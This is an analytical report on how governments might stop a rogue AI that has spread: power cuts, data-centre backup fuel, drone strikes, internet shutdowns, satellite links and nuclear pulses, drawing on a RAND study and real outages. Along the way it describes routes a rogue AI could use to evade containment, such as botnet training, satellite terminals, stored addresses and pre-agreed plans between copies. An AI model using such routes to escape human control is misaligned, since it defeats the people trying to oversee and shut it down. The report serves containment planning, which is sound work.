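The other kind of decentralised training would pool thousands of small data centres or home computers that belong to different people. Ege Erdil, an Epoch AI researcher, told Transformer in 2025 that training a frontier model this way was almost impossible because the internet is too slow and unreliable. A December 2025 analysis by a colleague at Epoch AI is more optimistic about the engineering. It finds that the bandwidth tricks could probably be combined to train far larger models than anyone has so far, although nobody had tested many of them at scale or together. On this view, the obstacle for such projects is a lack of chips.

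The largest models trained from scratch over the internet by then had 8 to 40 billion parameters and had each taken between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ calculations to train, about a thousandth of what Grok 4 took. For one of them, the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1, contributors' machines worked independently for 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes exchanging results. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 would score about 98 on its capabilities index, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4 from 2023. The largest active network, which was training a 72-billion-parameter model, had about a 300th of the computing power of a frontier data centre.

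These projects have been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier training. If both rates continued, the projects would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that they can keep finding chips so fast. It looks at two precedents, the volunteer protein-simulation project Folding@home and the Bitcoin network. Folding@home reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second at its peak. A network of that size could do about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations in 100 days, as many as training GPT-4 took. The machines that run Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion, enough to buy a gigawatt AI site and a frontier-sized training run.

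Bitcoin grew that large because it pays its participants. A training network would also have to pay people or persuade them to volunteer. Epoch AI concludes that such networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger but are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. Building one would be even harder for a rogue AI unless it used a botnet, and hijacked computers are poorly suited to training that takes months.

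One stage of training, reinforcement learning, is much easier to scatter. A model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Making the attempts is inference, so thousands of machines can do it separately, each with a slightly outdated copy of the model, and send back only text. In 2025, the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to train INTELLECT-2 from an existing 32-billion-parameter model. The machines that made the attempts did four times as much computing as those that updated the weights. Someone who starts from a good open-weight model can therefore skip the part of training that needs the fastest links.

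### What scattered machines do badly

Slow links also slow inference when a model is too big for one machine. Suppose people ran Kimi K3 on gaming cards in different homes, with 25 gigabytes of its weights on each. They would need 56 cards, and every token would pass through all of them in turn. If each hop between homes took 20 milliseconds, the model would write a little less than one token a second, and a 1,000-word answer would take nearly 25 minutes. The cards could work on many answers at once, so the network could still get a fair amount done, but each agent would be very slow. If one home computer switched off, every answer would be interrupted until another computer took its place.

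Small models avoid this problem but are weaker. Even the best models fall short on some ordinary work. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including the two at the top of its index, on real tasks from its own staff. None met the standard it expects of an employee. A model eight months or a year behind them would presumably do worse.

Some of the strongest AI results of 2026 also took many agents. According to Live Science, about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents worked for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. One agent working at the same speed would have needed a century.

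Running 10,000 AI agents may not require a giant data centre. If an eight-chip server can run 50 agents at once, which is plausible for a large open-weight model, the agents would need 200 servers and about 2 megawatts. OpenAI's model may need much more hardware per agent. Agents mostly exchange text, so the servers could be spread over several countries. Unlike a training run, the agents would lose little speed to slow connections.

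On the same assumption, the rogue AI imagined earlier, with 1,000 of these servers, could run 50,000 agents. If it used its 8,000 chips for training instead, at the 30% efficiency that Epoch AI assumes for large runs, they would do about as many calculations a second as Folding@home did at its peak. In 100 days it could train a model with as much computation as GPT-4 took, which is about a 25th of what Grok 4 took. Better training methods would make the result a good deal more capable than GPT-4, but probably worse than the open-weight models that anyone can already download.

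## What happens to AI when power is cut or a data centre is damaged

Machines that can run an AI stop at different times after a grid failure. A gaming computer shuts off immediately, but a large data centre may run for a day or more on its batteries and generators.

### Batteries, generators and fuel

A data centre's batteries only have to last until its diesel generators start. Some data centres instead use a heavy spinning flywheel, whose momentum generates electricity for the few seconds a diesel engine needs to start. The generators then run the servers and the cooling until the fuel runs out, unless a tanker delivers more.

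*SPARC* (Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how Europe's internet exchange points depend on the power grid, collects figures for how long each stage lasts.

| Source of power | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Flywheel | 10 to 30 seconds |
| Batteries | 5 to 10 minutes, sometimes 15 |
| Generators on stored fuel | At least 12 hours under the main industry standard; up to 48 hours at Microsoft |
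| Generators with deliveries | As long as tankers can get through |

The 12-hour minimum of stored fuel comes from the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres in four tiers. It is the same for every tier, because higher tiers require more spare equipment rather than more fuel. The minimum is calculated for a site running at its full design load, so a half-empty data centre could run for most of a day. The European standard, EN 50600, requires stored fuel and a delivery contract but sets no number of hours.

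Diesel suits small sites much better than giant ones. A large generator burns about a quarter of a litre for each kilowatt-hour, so a site drawing one gigawatt would need

1,000,000 kilowatts × 24 hours × 0.25 litres = 6 million litres a day

That is about 200 road tankers a day, or one every seven minutes. An older eight-chip server would need about 100 litres of fuel a day, even with cooling and a less efficient generator.

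Some operators may decide that a training site doesn't need generators for all its chips. If the power fails, training can restart from the last saved copy of the weights, and the company loses only the work done since. A power cut doesn't erase a finished model, because its weights are stored on disks that keep their contents without electricity. The operator can load them again when the power returns.

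### The Iberian blackout

The grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 Spanish time on 28 April 2025. Excessive voltage in southern Spain had made some power stations disconnect, and the failure spread within seconds. Nearly 60 million people lost power, according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026). Engineers took 12 hours to restore Portugal's grid and 16 to restore Spain's, though many places got power back sooner.

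Home routers went off immediately. People turned to their phones, so mobile traffic surged just as the masts lost mains power. Kehoe (2025), in *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, used signal data from phones to trace what happened in Portugal. Masts without batteries stopped working at once. The phone companies switched off their 5G equipment, which uses a lot of power, to make the remaining batteries last, but these ran down through the afternoon.

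How many customers a network kept connected depended mostly on its batteries. At the worst point, 16% of MEO's customers had no service, compared with nearly 30% at NOS, almost 70% at Vodafone and more than 90% at DIGI. MEO had large batteries at many of its masts. Most of DIGI's customers lost service within four hours and didn't get it back for more than a day, probably because central equipment in Lisbon had failed too.

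During the blackout in Spain and Portugal, mobile data in Spain lasted about two hours and calls about four, according to *Portugal and Spain blackout and its recovery* (Beck Peccoz, 2025), a talk about the experience of ESpanix, which runs internet exchange points in Madrid and Barcelona. All but one of the main Spanish data centres stayed on.

Traffic figures show the same contrast between data centres and their users. Hohlfeld's *When the Lights Went Out* reports that traffic at four large exchange points fell by 33 to 70% within minutes, then settled at the level of a normal night. Total internet traffic fell further, by about 90% in Portugal and 80% in Spain, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Iberian Outage Hits Telcos*. Some of the remaining traffic at the exchange points was only passing between other countries, according to emergenCITY's *What happens to the Internet when the power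 goes out*.

A blackout cuts local users off from AI models long before it stops the models running. An AI server in a Madrid data centre could have kept answering questions from France all afternoon, even though most people in Madrid couldn't have reached it.

The data centres did well partly because the blackout ended in time. ESpanix had power again around midnight, about eleven and a half hours after the failure. A fully loaded site with the minimum 12 hours of fuel would have had about half an hour left. Where the grid took the full 16 hours to return, such a site would have needed a fuel delivery, which had become very difficult because petrol stations were out of service and tankers were stuck in enormous traffic jams. Staff at one small data centre in Madrid took fuel from their own cars, and had 20 minutes' worth left when the grid came back.

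Generators can also break down before their fuel runs out. Hours into the blackout, the generators at one large data centre began to fail and parts of the building lost power. Hohlfeld's team found that this disturbed the routes between the world's networks more than the national blackout had. Parts of M9, a Moscow building important to Russia's internet, also lost power during a local outage on 18 August 2026, even though backup generators had started, according to Qrator Radar.

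The people in charge also lost contact with each other. ESpanix kept a satellite phone for emergencies, but it was useless because nobody else had a working phone. It now plans to send its executives to the data centre in person if the power fails. Officials who used a blackout to stop an AI would have the same trouble coordinating their next steps.

### Data centres that leave the grid by themselves

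Northern Virginia has one of the world's densest clusters of data centres. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a protective device failed on a high-voltage line there, and the voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds, each time for less than a tenth of a second. Demand on the grid then fell by about 1,500 megawatts, enough to supply more than a million American homes.

All of the lost demand came from data centres, according to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Their own controls, not the utility, had switched them to backup power to protect the servers and cooling equipment. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off* puts the number of sites at 60. Many had controls that keep a site on backup after several voltage dips until staff reconnect it by hand, so most of the demand didn't return for hours.

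Engineers have long planned for the sudden loss of a power station, but much less for a sudden drop in demand, which leaves the grid with too much power and raises its voltage and frequency. When this happened in 2024, the operators corrected it without much trouble.

A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. A line failed in northern Virginia, and data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power. This raised the grid's voltage, which caused more data centres to disconnect. In total, the regional grid lost about 3,800 megawatts of demand, nearly 4% of its load, according to its operator, PJM. PJM brought supply and demand back within normal limits in nine minutes. Six days before the event, federal regulators had ordered NERC to write binding rules for such customers. PJM expects that in 2027 they will be required to stay connected through brief disturbances.

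Unlike in a blackout, the grid still had power during these events, and the data centres disconnected from it. The events show that a data centre depends little on the grid from one hour to the next. They also suggest that disconnecting many large sites at once would endanger other users' power supply, so an orderly shutdown would have to reduce the sites' demand in steps.

### When the grid fails every day

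Ukraine has had both short and long power failures. The 2015 cyberattack described earlier shut down at least 27 substations, but only for hours, so a data centre with 12 hours of fuel could have kept running. Since October 2022 Russia has attacked substations and power stations with missiles and drones. According to an IEA report cited by Shreedhar and colleagues, about half of the country's large substations were damaged in 2022–23, and the worst-affected regions had electricity for only a few hours a day.

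Backup power built for rare emergencies is poorly suited to repeated attacks on the grid. Suppose a data centre gets four hours of grid power a day. Its generators have to run for the other 20, so a 12-hour tank needs filling five times every three days. A gigawatt site would burn 5 million litres of diesel a day for as long as the attacks continued. A mobile mast with a four-hour battery would work for perhaps eight hours a day, if four hours of supply were enough to recharge it.

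Small equipment is easier to keep running during a power cut. A home router uses about 10 watts, so a battery pack the size of a book can run it for most of a day. Many fibre lines need no electricity between the provider's building and the home, so the connection works if both ends have power. People who expect more cuts also have good reason to buy batteries, solar panels and generators. Repeated cuts would therefore probably become less effective at stopping small computers, while the cost of running a large site would keep rising.

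### Drone strikes on data centres in the Gulf

Physical damage lasts much longer than a blackout. The clearest case so far involves Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power from data centres around the world. AWS groups its data centres into regions and splits each region into several availability zones with separate power supplies, so that if one zone fails, the others should keep working.

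On 1 March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones struck two AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Another strike landed near a facility in Bahrain and damaged it. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* describes this as possibly the first time anyone had targeted such data centres in a war. The strikes damaged buildings and power equipment, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage, according to an AWS statement in The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain disrupting services* (2026).

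Mike Chapple of the University of Notre Dame explained in Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) that Amazon can normally lose one data centre with little effect, because others in the zone take over its work. If it loses several, the rest may not have enough capacity. Developing Telecoms' *AWS says restoring UAE and Bahrain cloud regions will ‘take several months’* reports that the two UAE facilities were in different zones. The strikes therefore damaged two of the region's three zones.

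Customers moved much faster than AWS could repair the buildings. The ride-hailing company Careem and the delivery company Talabat were among those whose services failed or slowed, and both were running again within days. EnterpriseAM, a news outlet that used the damaged region, moved its website to another AWS region and restored the missing data by hand from its local systems.

At the end of April, AWS still couldn't reliably support its customers' applications in the UAE. Full recovery could take nearly half a year, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026). Disruption to a second zone in Bahrain that month took the whole region offline.

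On 15 September AWS said it could not recover data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). Several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE could not be restarted, according to Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026). AWS told Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, that most customers had by then set up in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach.

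The effect on AI is less clear. The US military runs an unclassified version of Claude on AWS but didn't disclose whether the strikes affected its work.

Finished model weights don't change, so in that respect an AI model is easier to move than a bank's records, where even a recent backup is slightly out of date because the records change every second. A company usually keeps copies of the weights elsewhere, so they would survive the loss of any one building.

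An ordinary website can run on almost any server, but an AI model that moves to another site needs scarce AI chips there. If every suitable chip is busy, the model has to displace other work. Destroying a site therefore reduces the total AI work done in the world, even if no model is lost. The reduction from any one site would be small, since even the largest holds only a tiny part of the world's AI computing power.

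### What a Texas grid operator can disconnect

When electricity supply is about to fall short of demand, grid operators order utilities to disconnect some customers so that the whole grid doesn't collapse. Texas had to do this in February 2021, after cold weather disabled power stations and their fuel supplies. More than 4.5 million people lost power, and the cuts continued for nearly three days.

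Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law, makes large electricity users share in such cuts. It applies to data centres and other customers that connect directly to the high-voltage transmission grid after 31 December 2025, according to Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature adopts new law regarding large load interconnection and operation*. Hospitals and other critical customers are exempt. Customers of 75 megawatts or more can also join a voluntary programme, in which they agree to use less power or switch to backup generation when a utility asks, according to Utility Dive.

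Under another clause, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, can have a utility tell a large site with backup generators either to run them or to cut its consumption in an emergency. ERCOT first has to use almost every other service it can buy, according to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis*. The clause applies to generators that can supply at least half of the site's demand but can't send power to the grid, and it doesn't override limits on emissions, according to COMPASS (2025).

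The law is meant to leave more electricity for everyone else, not to stop the servers, so a data centre that switches to diesel complies even if every chip is still running. If its generators cover only half of its demand, it has to turn off about half of its servers, but it can choose which models to keep running.

Even if a data centre is completely disconnected from the grid, it falls back on batteries and then on generators for as long as they have fuel, just as it would in a blackout. A site with on-site generation, such as the gas plants that many developers are planning, may be unaffected and can run for as long as gas arrives through the pipeline. To stop it, people would have to shut down the plant or its fuel supply, or have the operator turn off the servers. Turning off the servers is quicker and works with any source of power, but it depends on the operator's cooperation.

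The law could still help a government that wanted to stop an AI. Customers have to tell their utility what backup generators they have, and the utility passes this on to ERCOT. Officials would therefore know which sites could keep running without the grid, though they would also need to know how much fuel each one had. The law deals only with electricity shortages, so it doesn't settle whether anyone could lawfully order a disconnection to stop an AI.

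### What stops first, and who else loses power

The table gives rough times for a complete grid failure in one region. The times for home equipment are estimates from typical battery sizes and power use.

| System | When it stops | What could keep it running |
|---|---|---|
| Home router or desktop computer | At once | A home battery could run a gaming computer for about 16 hours; solar panels could extend that |
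| Laptop running a model at full power | After an hour or two | A car battery or small generator |
| Mobile mast | At once to about eight hours | Larger batteries or a generator |
| Large data centre on diesel | After 12 to 48 hours | Fuel deliveries |
| Data centre with its own gas plant | Not while gas arrives | – |
| Any machine outside the region | Not at all | – |

A blackout is a poor way to stop an AI in a large data centre, because many services people rely on fail first. In Spain, trains, traffic lights, lifts and card payments failed immediately, and phones followed within hours, while the main data centres were still running. Hospitals, airports and the water supply kept working, but a longer blackout would have left them competing with the data centres for diesel. To be fairly sure that a region's large data centres had run out of fuel, people would have to leave the whole region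 without electricity for a day or more. Many of those most at risk would be patients and elderly people at home.

Cutting power to a single site spares its neighbours. The site's backup fuel lasts just as long as it would in a regional blackout, but officials can block new deliveries to the site without stopping those to hospitals. This works only on sites that people have identified. A regional blackout would also cut power to hidden machines, and would stop hijacked home computers long before data centres. But copies of the AI in other regions would keep running, and any copy saved on a disk could start again once power returned.

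## Whether the internet can be cut off

A machine that holds an AI's weights can run it without a connection, so cutting off the internet would not stop existing copies from running. But it could keep them from spreading to new machines, working together and reaching people. Governments have shut down the internet across whole countries many times, but nobody has tried to shut it down worldwide.

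In a paper published by RAND in November 2025, Vermeer asks what the United States could do, alone and at short notice, about a rogue AI whose copies have spread around the world or soon will. He assumes the government has established that the AI poses a likely, imminent and catastrophic danger. He examines three options that could have global reach: shutting down the internet, exploding nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics, and releasing another AI to fight the rogue one. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and any attempt to deter the rogue AI or bargain with it.

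These assumptions are close to the worst case. An option that fails under them might still work against a weaker AI, but people would probably have less destructive ways to deal with that AI.

### Routes

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. Each one announces to its neighbours which addresses it can deliver packets to, and the neighbours pass the announcement on, until networks everywhere have a route to those addresses. A fairly small group of very large backbone networks connects the rest. According to Vermeer, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable if all the backbone networks withdrew their routes at once.

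To cut off the internet by withdrawing routes, the US government would need to control almost all the backbone companies at once, and most of them are probably based in other countries. Monitoring systems would detect a change on that scale, and many networks would automatically reverse it or filter it out. A capable AI might also set up new routes through smaller networks and machines it controlled. Vermeer thinks withdrawing routes could work if none of these problems arose, but that a very capable AI could probably find other routes.

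### Names

People type names such as rand.org, and a directory called the domain name system translates them into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations operate the 13 root servers at the top of this directory, which have nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Nine of the twelve have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer thinks the United States could target the name system more easily than the routes, because those three countries are friendly to it.

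Shutting down the internet's root name servers would take effect slowly, because many other servers keep copies of the root information and recent answers. Most address lookups would fail only after about a day. An AI could also avoid the name system, which Vermeer calls "a solution to a human problem", by storing the numerical addresses it needed.

An accident in Germany shows that a fault in the internet's naming system can cut off people before it cuts off programs. On 5 May 2026 the organisation that runs the .de directory made a mistake while replacing its cryptographic keys, and servers that check the keys began rejecting every .de name. *Natural disasters and government interference* (Ohlsen, 2026), a review by Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, reports that pages wouldn't load, email bounced and apps timed out until after one o'clock the next morning. The websites'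 own servers were still connected, so a program that already had their numerical addresses could have kept exchanging data with them.

### Exchange points and cables

The third method is to physically disconnect the internet exchange points and the submarine cables. Vermeer cites one count of more than 1,500 active exchange points and another of more than 1,000, and there are about 600 cables. Disconnecting them all would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and the agreement of nearly every country. Even then, satellites and the private links between large companies would still work. Vermeer concludes that nobody could physically disconnect the whole internet fast enough to matter.

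Heavily disrupting the internet would be much easier than cutting it off completely. A few exchange points carry a disproportionate share of international traffic, and Vermeer estimates that losing the 10 to 20 largest, along with the most important groups of cables, would probably disrupt a large majority of internet traffic. This estimate is rough because nobody measures all the traffic on private links. For the same reason, it seems hard to believe one estimate he cites, that 50 to 70% of all internet traffic passed through a single county in Virginia in 2016.

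Disrupting most traffic may not do much to an AI. Most internet traffic is video, and a text conversation between two AI agents needs only about 3.2 kilobits a second, as calculated earlier for a chatbot. Suppose a country normally exchanges a terabit (a thousand gigabits) a second with the rest of the world, and a shutdown blocks 99% of it. The remaining 10 gigabits a second could carry

10,000,000 kilobits ÷ 3.2 kilobits = about 3 million conversations

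at once. It could also carry the 377-gigabyte weights of GLM-5.2, the large Chinese model described earlier, in five minutes. So the share of traffic that a shutdown removes is a poor measure of how well it contains an AI. What matters more is whether the AI can get onto the connections that remain.

### What happens when a cable breaks

When a cable is accidentally broken, the internet normally reroutes traffic within seconds to minutes, without any human decision. The routers at each end withdraw the routes that used the cable, and other routers switch to their next-best route. Repairing a cable at sea takes days or weeks, but users notice the break only if the remaining routes are too few or too full.

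In November 2024, two cables under the Baltic Sea were severed within two days. The cuts had little or no observable effect on the affected countries, largely because Europe has many alternative connections, according to a summary listed in *No hallucinations here*, a page on Cloudflare's blog.

A fibre cut near the Caribbean island of Saint Lucia on 21 June 2026 reduced the traffic of Karib Cable, one of the country's largest internet providers, to almost nothing for about 20 hours. Ohlsen reports that traffic from the whole country fell by about 60%. The other providers stayed connected, but Karib Cable's customers couldn't switch to them automatically.

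Cable damage can be worse than this where several cables fail together or a country depends on a single cable. In the last quarter of 2025, Cloudflare recorded only one government-ordered shutdown, but several cable cuts that badly disrupted connections in a number of countries.

Cutting cables to contain an AI would isolate small islands and poorly connected countries first, but most of the world's AI chips are in the places where a single cut makes the least difference.

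### Countries that cut themselves off

Governments can usually cut off the internet without touching a cable. The human rights organisation Access Now counted at least 313 deliberate shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 the year before, according to Telecompaper's *Vodafone research examines growing trend of deliberate internet restrictions*. Many are local or brief. In 2026 Sudan turned off the internet ten times in eleven days, for about three and a half hours each time, to stop students cheating in exams. But Rosson and Anthonio's (2026) report for Access Now, *Deliberately forgotten*, finds that shutdowns with no announced end are becoming more common every year.

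Egypt's government was the first to cut off a large, well-connected population, during the protests against President Hosni Mubarak. On the evening of 27 January 2011, the rest of the world had routes to 2,928 blocks of Egyptian addresses. About 2,500 of them disappeared within 20 minutes, and only 176 were left by 23:30 GMT (Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues, 2013, *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship*). One provider, whose customers included the stock exchange and the National Bank of Egypt, stayed connected for another four days. When the government ended the shutdown on 2 February, most of the routes came back in under half an hour.

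Egypt had already cut off the internet nationwide, which is roughly what Vermeer considers for the whole world. The government could do this by giving one order to a few companies, and most of their foreign cables ran to a single building in Cairo.

Afghanistan's Taliban government turned off the national fibre-optic network at about five in the afternoon on 29 September 2025, Kentik (2025) reports. Mobile phones depended on the same fibre, so for 48 hours Afghans couldn't make mobile calls or send text messages either, according to the United Nations' *Out of reach* (2025). IODA, a monitoring project at Georgia Tech, got responses to fewer than 5% of its test signals, according to its *Taliban Expands Moral Crackdown In Afghanistan* (2025). Some people travelled to border towns to pick up a signal from Iran or Pakistan, AFP's *Error 404* (2025) reports.

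### Iran's two shutdowns of 2026

Iran has developed a more selective method. In June 2025, during its war with Israel, the government blocked nearly all foreign traffic for two and a half days without withdrawing its routes. In January 2026, as protests spread across the country, it used the same method for much longer.

Iran's shutdown began on the evening of 8 January, and it took more than two hours to stop almost all traffic in and out of the country. *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting* (Madory, 2026), an analysis for the network-monitoring company Kentik, found that about 98% of Iran's ordinary routes were still in place. Foreign networks could still send packets towards Iran, but equipment at the border discarded them. This let the authorities admit particular people and services while blocking everyone else, which is called whitelisting. Egypt couldn't do this once it had withdrawn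 its routes, because foreign networks then had no route for an approved user's packets.

Iran had also spent over a decade building a domestic network that was supposed to work without the outside world. In January the authorities shut much of it down too, along with mobile and landline phones, according to Filter.Watch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (2026). Enough of the network survived for volunteers to run a messaging app for hundreds of thousands of people. Other domestic services failed because they had hidden dependencies on foreign ones. For example, systems that texted one-time passwords relied on message gateways abroad, according to CircleID, a website about internet infrastructure.

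Text messages returned after about a week, then Iranian apps and shops, and then a few foreign services such as Google Search. A broader restoration began on 27 January. In mid-February traffic was still at 59% of its earlier level.

A second shutdown began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Cloudflare (2026) reports that traffic fell to well under 1% of its previous level and stayed very low for 88 days. This time a slow domestic network kept running, with basic services and state-controlled news. Officials and other favoured users had full internet access, and phone companies began selling "Internet Pro" SIM cards to a limited group. The government began to restore access on 26 May, and traffic reached 40% of the year's peak that day.

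The monitoring group NetBlocks considers Iran's outage the longest nationwide one ever recorded, according to SBS (2026). But *Iran's Internet Blackout* (Madory, 2026) reports that Libya had a shutdown of nearly six months in 2011. Iran's affected more people, since Iran has about 15 times as many people as Libya had then.

| Shutdown | Length | Loss | What kept working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 2011 | Just over 5 days | Routes to 94% of address blocks | Stock exchange and some banks, for four days |
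| Afghanistan, 2025 | 48 hours | Over 95% of responses to test signals; mobile calls and texts | Foreign mobile signals near the borders |
| Iran, January 2026 | About 19 days | Nearly all foreign traffic; at first, many domestic services and phones | A few approved users; parts of the domestic network; some satellite links |
| Iran, February to May 2026 | 88 days | Over 99% of foreign traffic at the start | Domestic network; a growing number of approved users; some satellite links |

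These cases show that a government can cut off 90 million people for months. Whitelisting also looks like a better model for containing an AI than a complete shutdown, because hospitals and utilities could stay connected. But an AI would only need to get into one approved machine, so anyone trying to contain it would have to decide which computers to trust, rather than which people, as officials did in Iran.

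### Why Iran can do what the United States can't

Nearly all of Iran's foreign internet traffic passes through two gateways, and a state company runs the larger one. Iranian internet providers are separate businesses, but they buy their foreign connections from that company. The government can therefore disconnect all of them at almost the same time without asking any of them to act, as *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (2026) explains.

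In 2012, *Could an Internet Blackout Happen In Your Country?* counted the companies in each country that had their own connections to foreign networks. Its author, James Cowie, was chief technology officer of Renesys, a company that monitored internet routes. The count is roughly the number of companies a government would have to call to cut the country off.

| Companies with foreign connections | Countries and territories | Cowie's view of the risk | Examples |
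|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 61 | Severe | Syria, Libya, Ethiopia |
| 3 to 9 | 72 | Significant | Egypt, Iran, Pakistan |
| 10 to about 40 | 58 | Low; a shutdown might take days or weeks | India, China, Mexico |
| More than 40 | 32 | Very low | United States, Canada, Netherlands |

To separate every country from every other, governments would have to give at least

61 × 1 + 72 × 3 + 58 × 10 + 32 × 41 = about 2,200

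orders, counting a company once for each country it operates in. Well over half of those would go to companies in the 32 best-connected countries. The true number is probably higher now, because countries have generally added connections since 2012.

Vermeer suggests that the United States might be able to isolate itself if it forced every American backbone company to withdraw its routes. Cowie's count gives some reason to doubt this, because many smaller companies have their own foreign connections.

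Counting companies can also be misleading. Cowie placed Afghanistan in the low-risk group and wrote that its government was "powerless to turn off the national Internet", because the country had several satellite providers and land links to three neighbours. Thirteen years later the Taliban turned it off, when much of the country's service, including mobile phones, depended on one fibre network. Cowie had warned that companies that look independent may share the same cable, which seems to be what happened in Afghanistan.

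If a country cuts itself off from the global internet, its domestic networks can still carry an AI from one machine to another. In the United States, where the largest AI data centres are, that would leave an enormous network open. To contain an AI already inside the country, the government would have to break up the domestic network as well. Iran did something close to that in January, but began to restore services after about a week, which Filter.Watch attributes mainly to the economic cost of the shutdown.

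### What satellite links change

A satellite terminal sends its signal over the border instead of through a gateway. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, has operated in Iran for more than three years without a licence. Iran complained to the International Telecommunication Union, whose radio board strongly urged Norway, one of the countries responsible for registering the satellites, to have the service disabled. The board cannot enforce its decisions, and the service continued.

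The Iranian government then passed a law equating Starlink use with espionage, which is punishable by death, and began jamming the signal in parts of some cities. Volunteers with smuggled terminals still connected thousands of people during the January shutdown. That was a tiny fraction of the population, and Madory doubts that any such tools could restore service to 90 million people.

An AI would need much less connectivity than a population of 90 million, for whom a few thousand terminals make little difference. Even one terminal could be enough to stop an AI from being contained. At 15 megabits a second, it could send the weights of GLM-5.2 to a machine abroad in a little over two days. It could also relay instructions to thousands of agents.

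Satellite internet is also easier to turn off in one respect, because the company that runs it can disable its terminals. A whole network can also fail at once. The news digest Briefly lists a Starlink software failure among the internet disruptions of July to September 2025. A national government can't easily stop a foreign service, but the American government has authority over SpaceX, which runs Starlink. So satellite links weaken control of the internet much more for a country like Iran than for the United States. But China is building its own satellite networks, and a worldwide shutdown would need its cooperation too.

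### What an isolated copy can still do

Egypt's shutdown was an unplanned test of two kinds of malicious software. Dainotti and colleagues tracked them with a network telescope, a large block of unused internet addresses. Nobody has a legitimate reason to send packets to these addresses, so most of what arrives comes from infected computers scanning for others to infect.

Many Egyptian computers were infected with Conficker, a worm that searched for new victims without outside commands. Some of them kept sending packets during the shutdown, because a network can sometimes still send packets after its routes are withdrawn, even though it can't receive them. Other Egyptian computers belonged to a botnet and apparently needed commands from a controller abroad. When infected machines around the world began a coordinated search for vulnerable computers on 31 January, those in Egypt took no part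 until shortly after the country reconnected.

An AI model could run in a data centre and direct programs on many hijacked computers, most of them too weak to run the model themselves. Cutting the connection leaves those programs without instructions, so they stop or repeat whatever they did last. An AI could also run on many computers that each hold their own copy of the weights, in which case each copy keeps running without the connection.

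A copy of an AI that is cut off from the global internet can still think, write software and attack any machine on the same local network. It can spread within the country if the domestic internet is working. It can also control equipment connected to its own site and talk to people nearby if phones work. But it can't rent servers abroad, move money or combine its work with that of distant copies. The agents in a large project, like the 10,000 used on the Navier–Stokes problem, would be split into small groups.

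Copies could also agree on a plan before the shutdown. Each would have a clock, so they could act on the same day without exchanging a message, although they couldn't adjust the plan if circumstances changed.

The Egyptian botnet also shows the risk of reconnecting too early, since five days without a controller did no lasting harm to the infected machines. For this reason, Vermeer stresses that each of the three ways of shutting down the internet would at best contain an AI, not eradicate it.

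### What people lose

A shutdown could make the copies easier to find and erase. As long as they can't reach other machines, they can't reinfect the ones that people have cleaned, even if the search takes weeks.

But the searchers would need the network too. System administrators normally inspect and repair servers remotely, and security companies use the internet to send out the information that identifies an infection. Without it, somebody would have to visit each site with the right tools and know what to look for. As Vermeer points out, people would also have to coordinate this work without the internet, and in Afghanistan they couldn't have used mobile phones either.

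Shutting down the internet disrupts far more than the search. Vermeer lists finance, public safety, traffic control, military operations and industrial control systems among the functions that depend on it. CBS News (2025) reports that during Afghanistan's shutdown, air traffic control went offline, flights stopped and banking services became inaccessible. Iran's communications minister put the direct cost of the country's shutdown at $35.7 million a day, according to NIAC, an Iranian-American organisation.

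Iran's officials avoided much of this because they had arranged privileged connections years earlier. A government planning to contain an AI could likewise give the searchers a network physically disconnected from the internet. Beforehand, it would have to build and test that network and find out which supposedly independent services would fail, as Iran's password systems did.

### Nuclear pulses and AI that hunts AI

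Vermeer's other two options might destroy copies as well as isolate them. The first is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude, which would create a powerful electromagnetic pulse. The pulse induces sudden high voltages in wires and can damage the electronics connected to them.

Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, an area roughly the size of Iceland. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering just a tenth of it would take

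15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions

and Vermeer estimates that the mainland United States alone would need 50 to 100. Even then, many computers might survive. A windowless building with metal walls reduces the strength of the pulse about tenfold, and many large data centres are built somewhat like that. The power grid, with its long exposed wires, would probably suffer more than the chips.

People would therefore lose their electricity and communications, while an AI with protected machines and its own power might keep running. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable, and that cutting the power would be better where people know which data centres to target.

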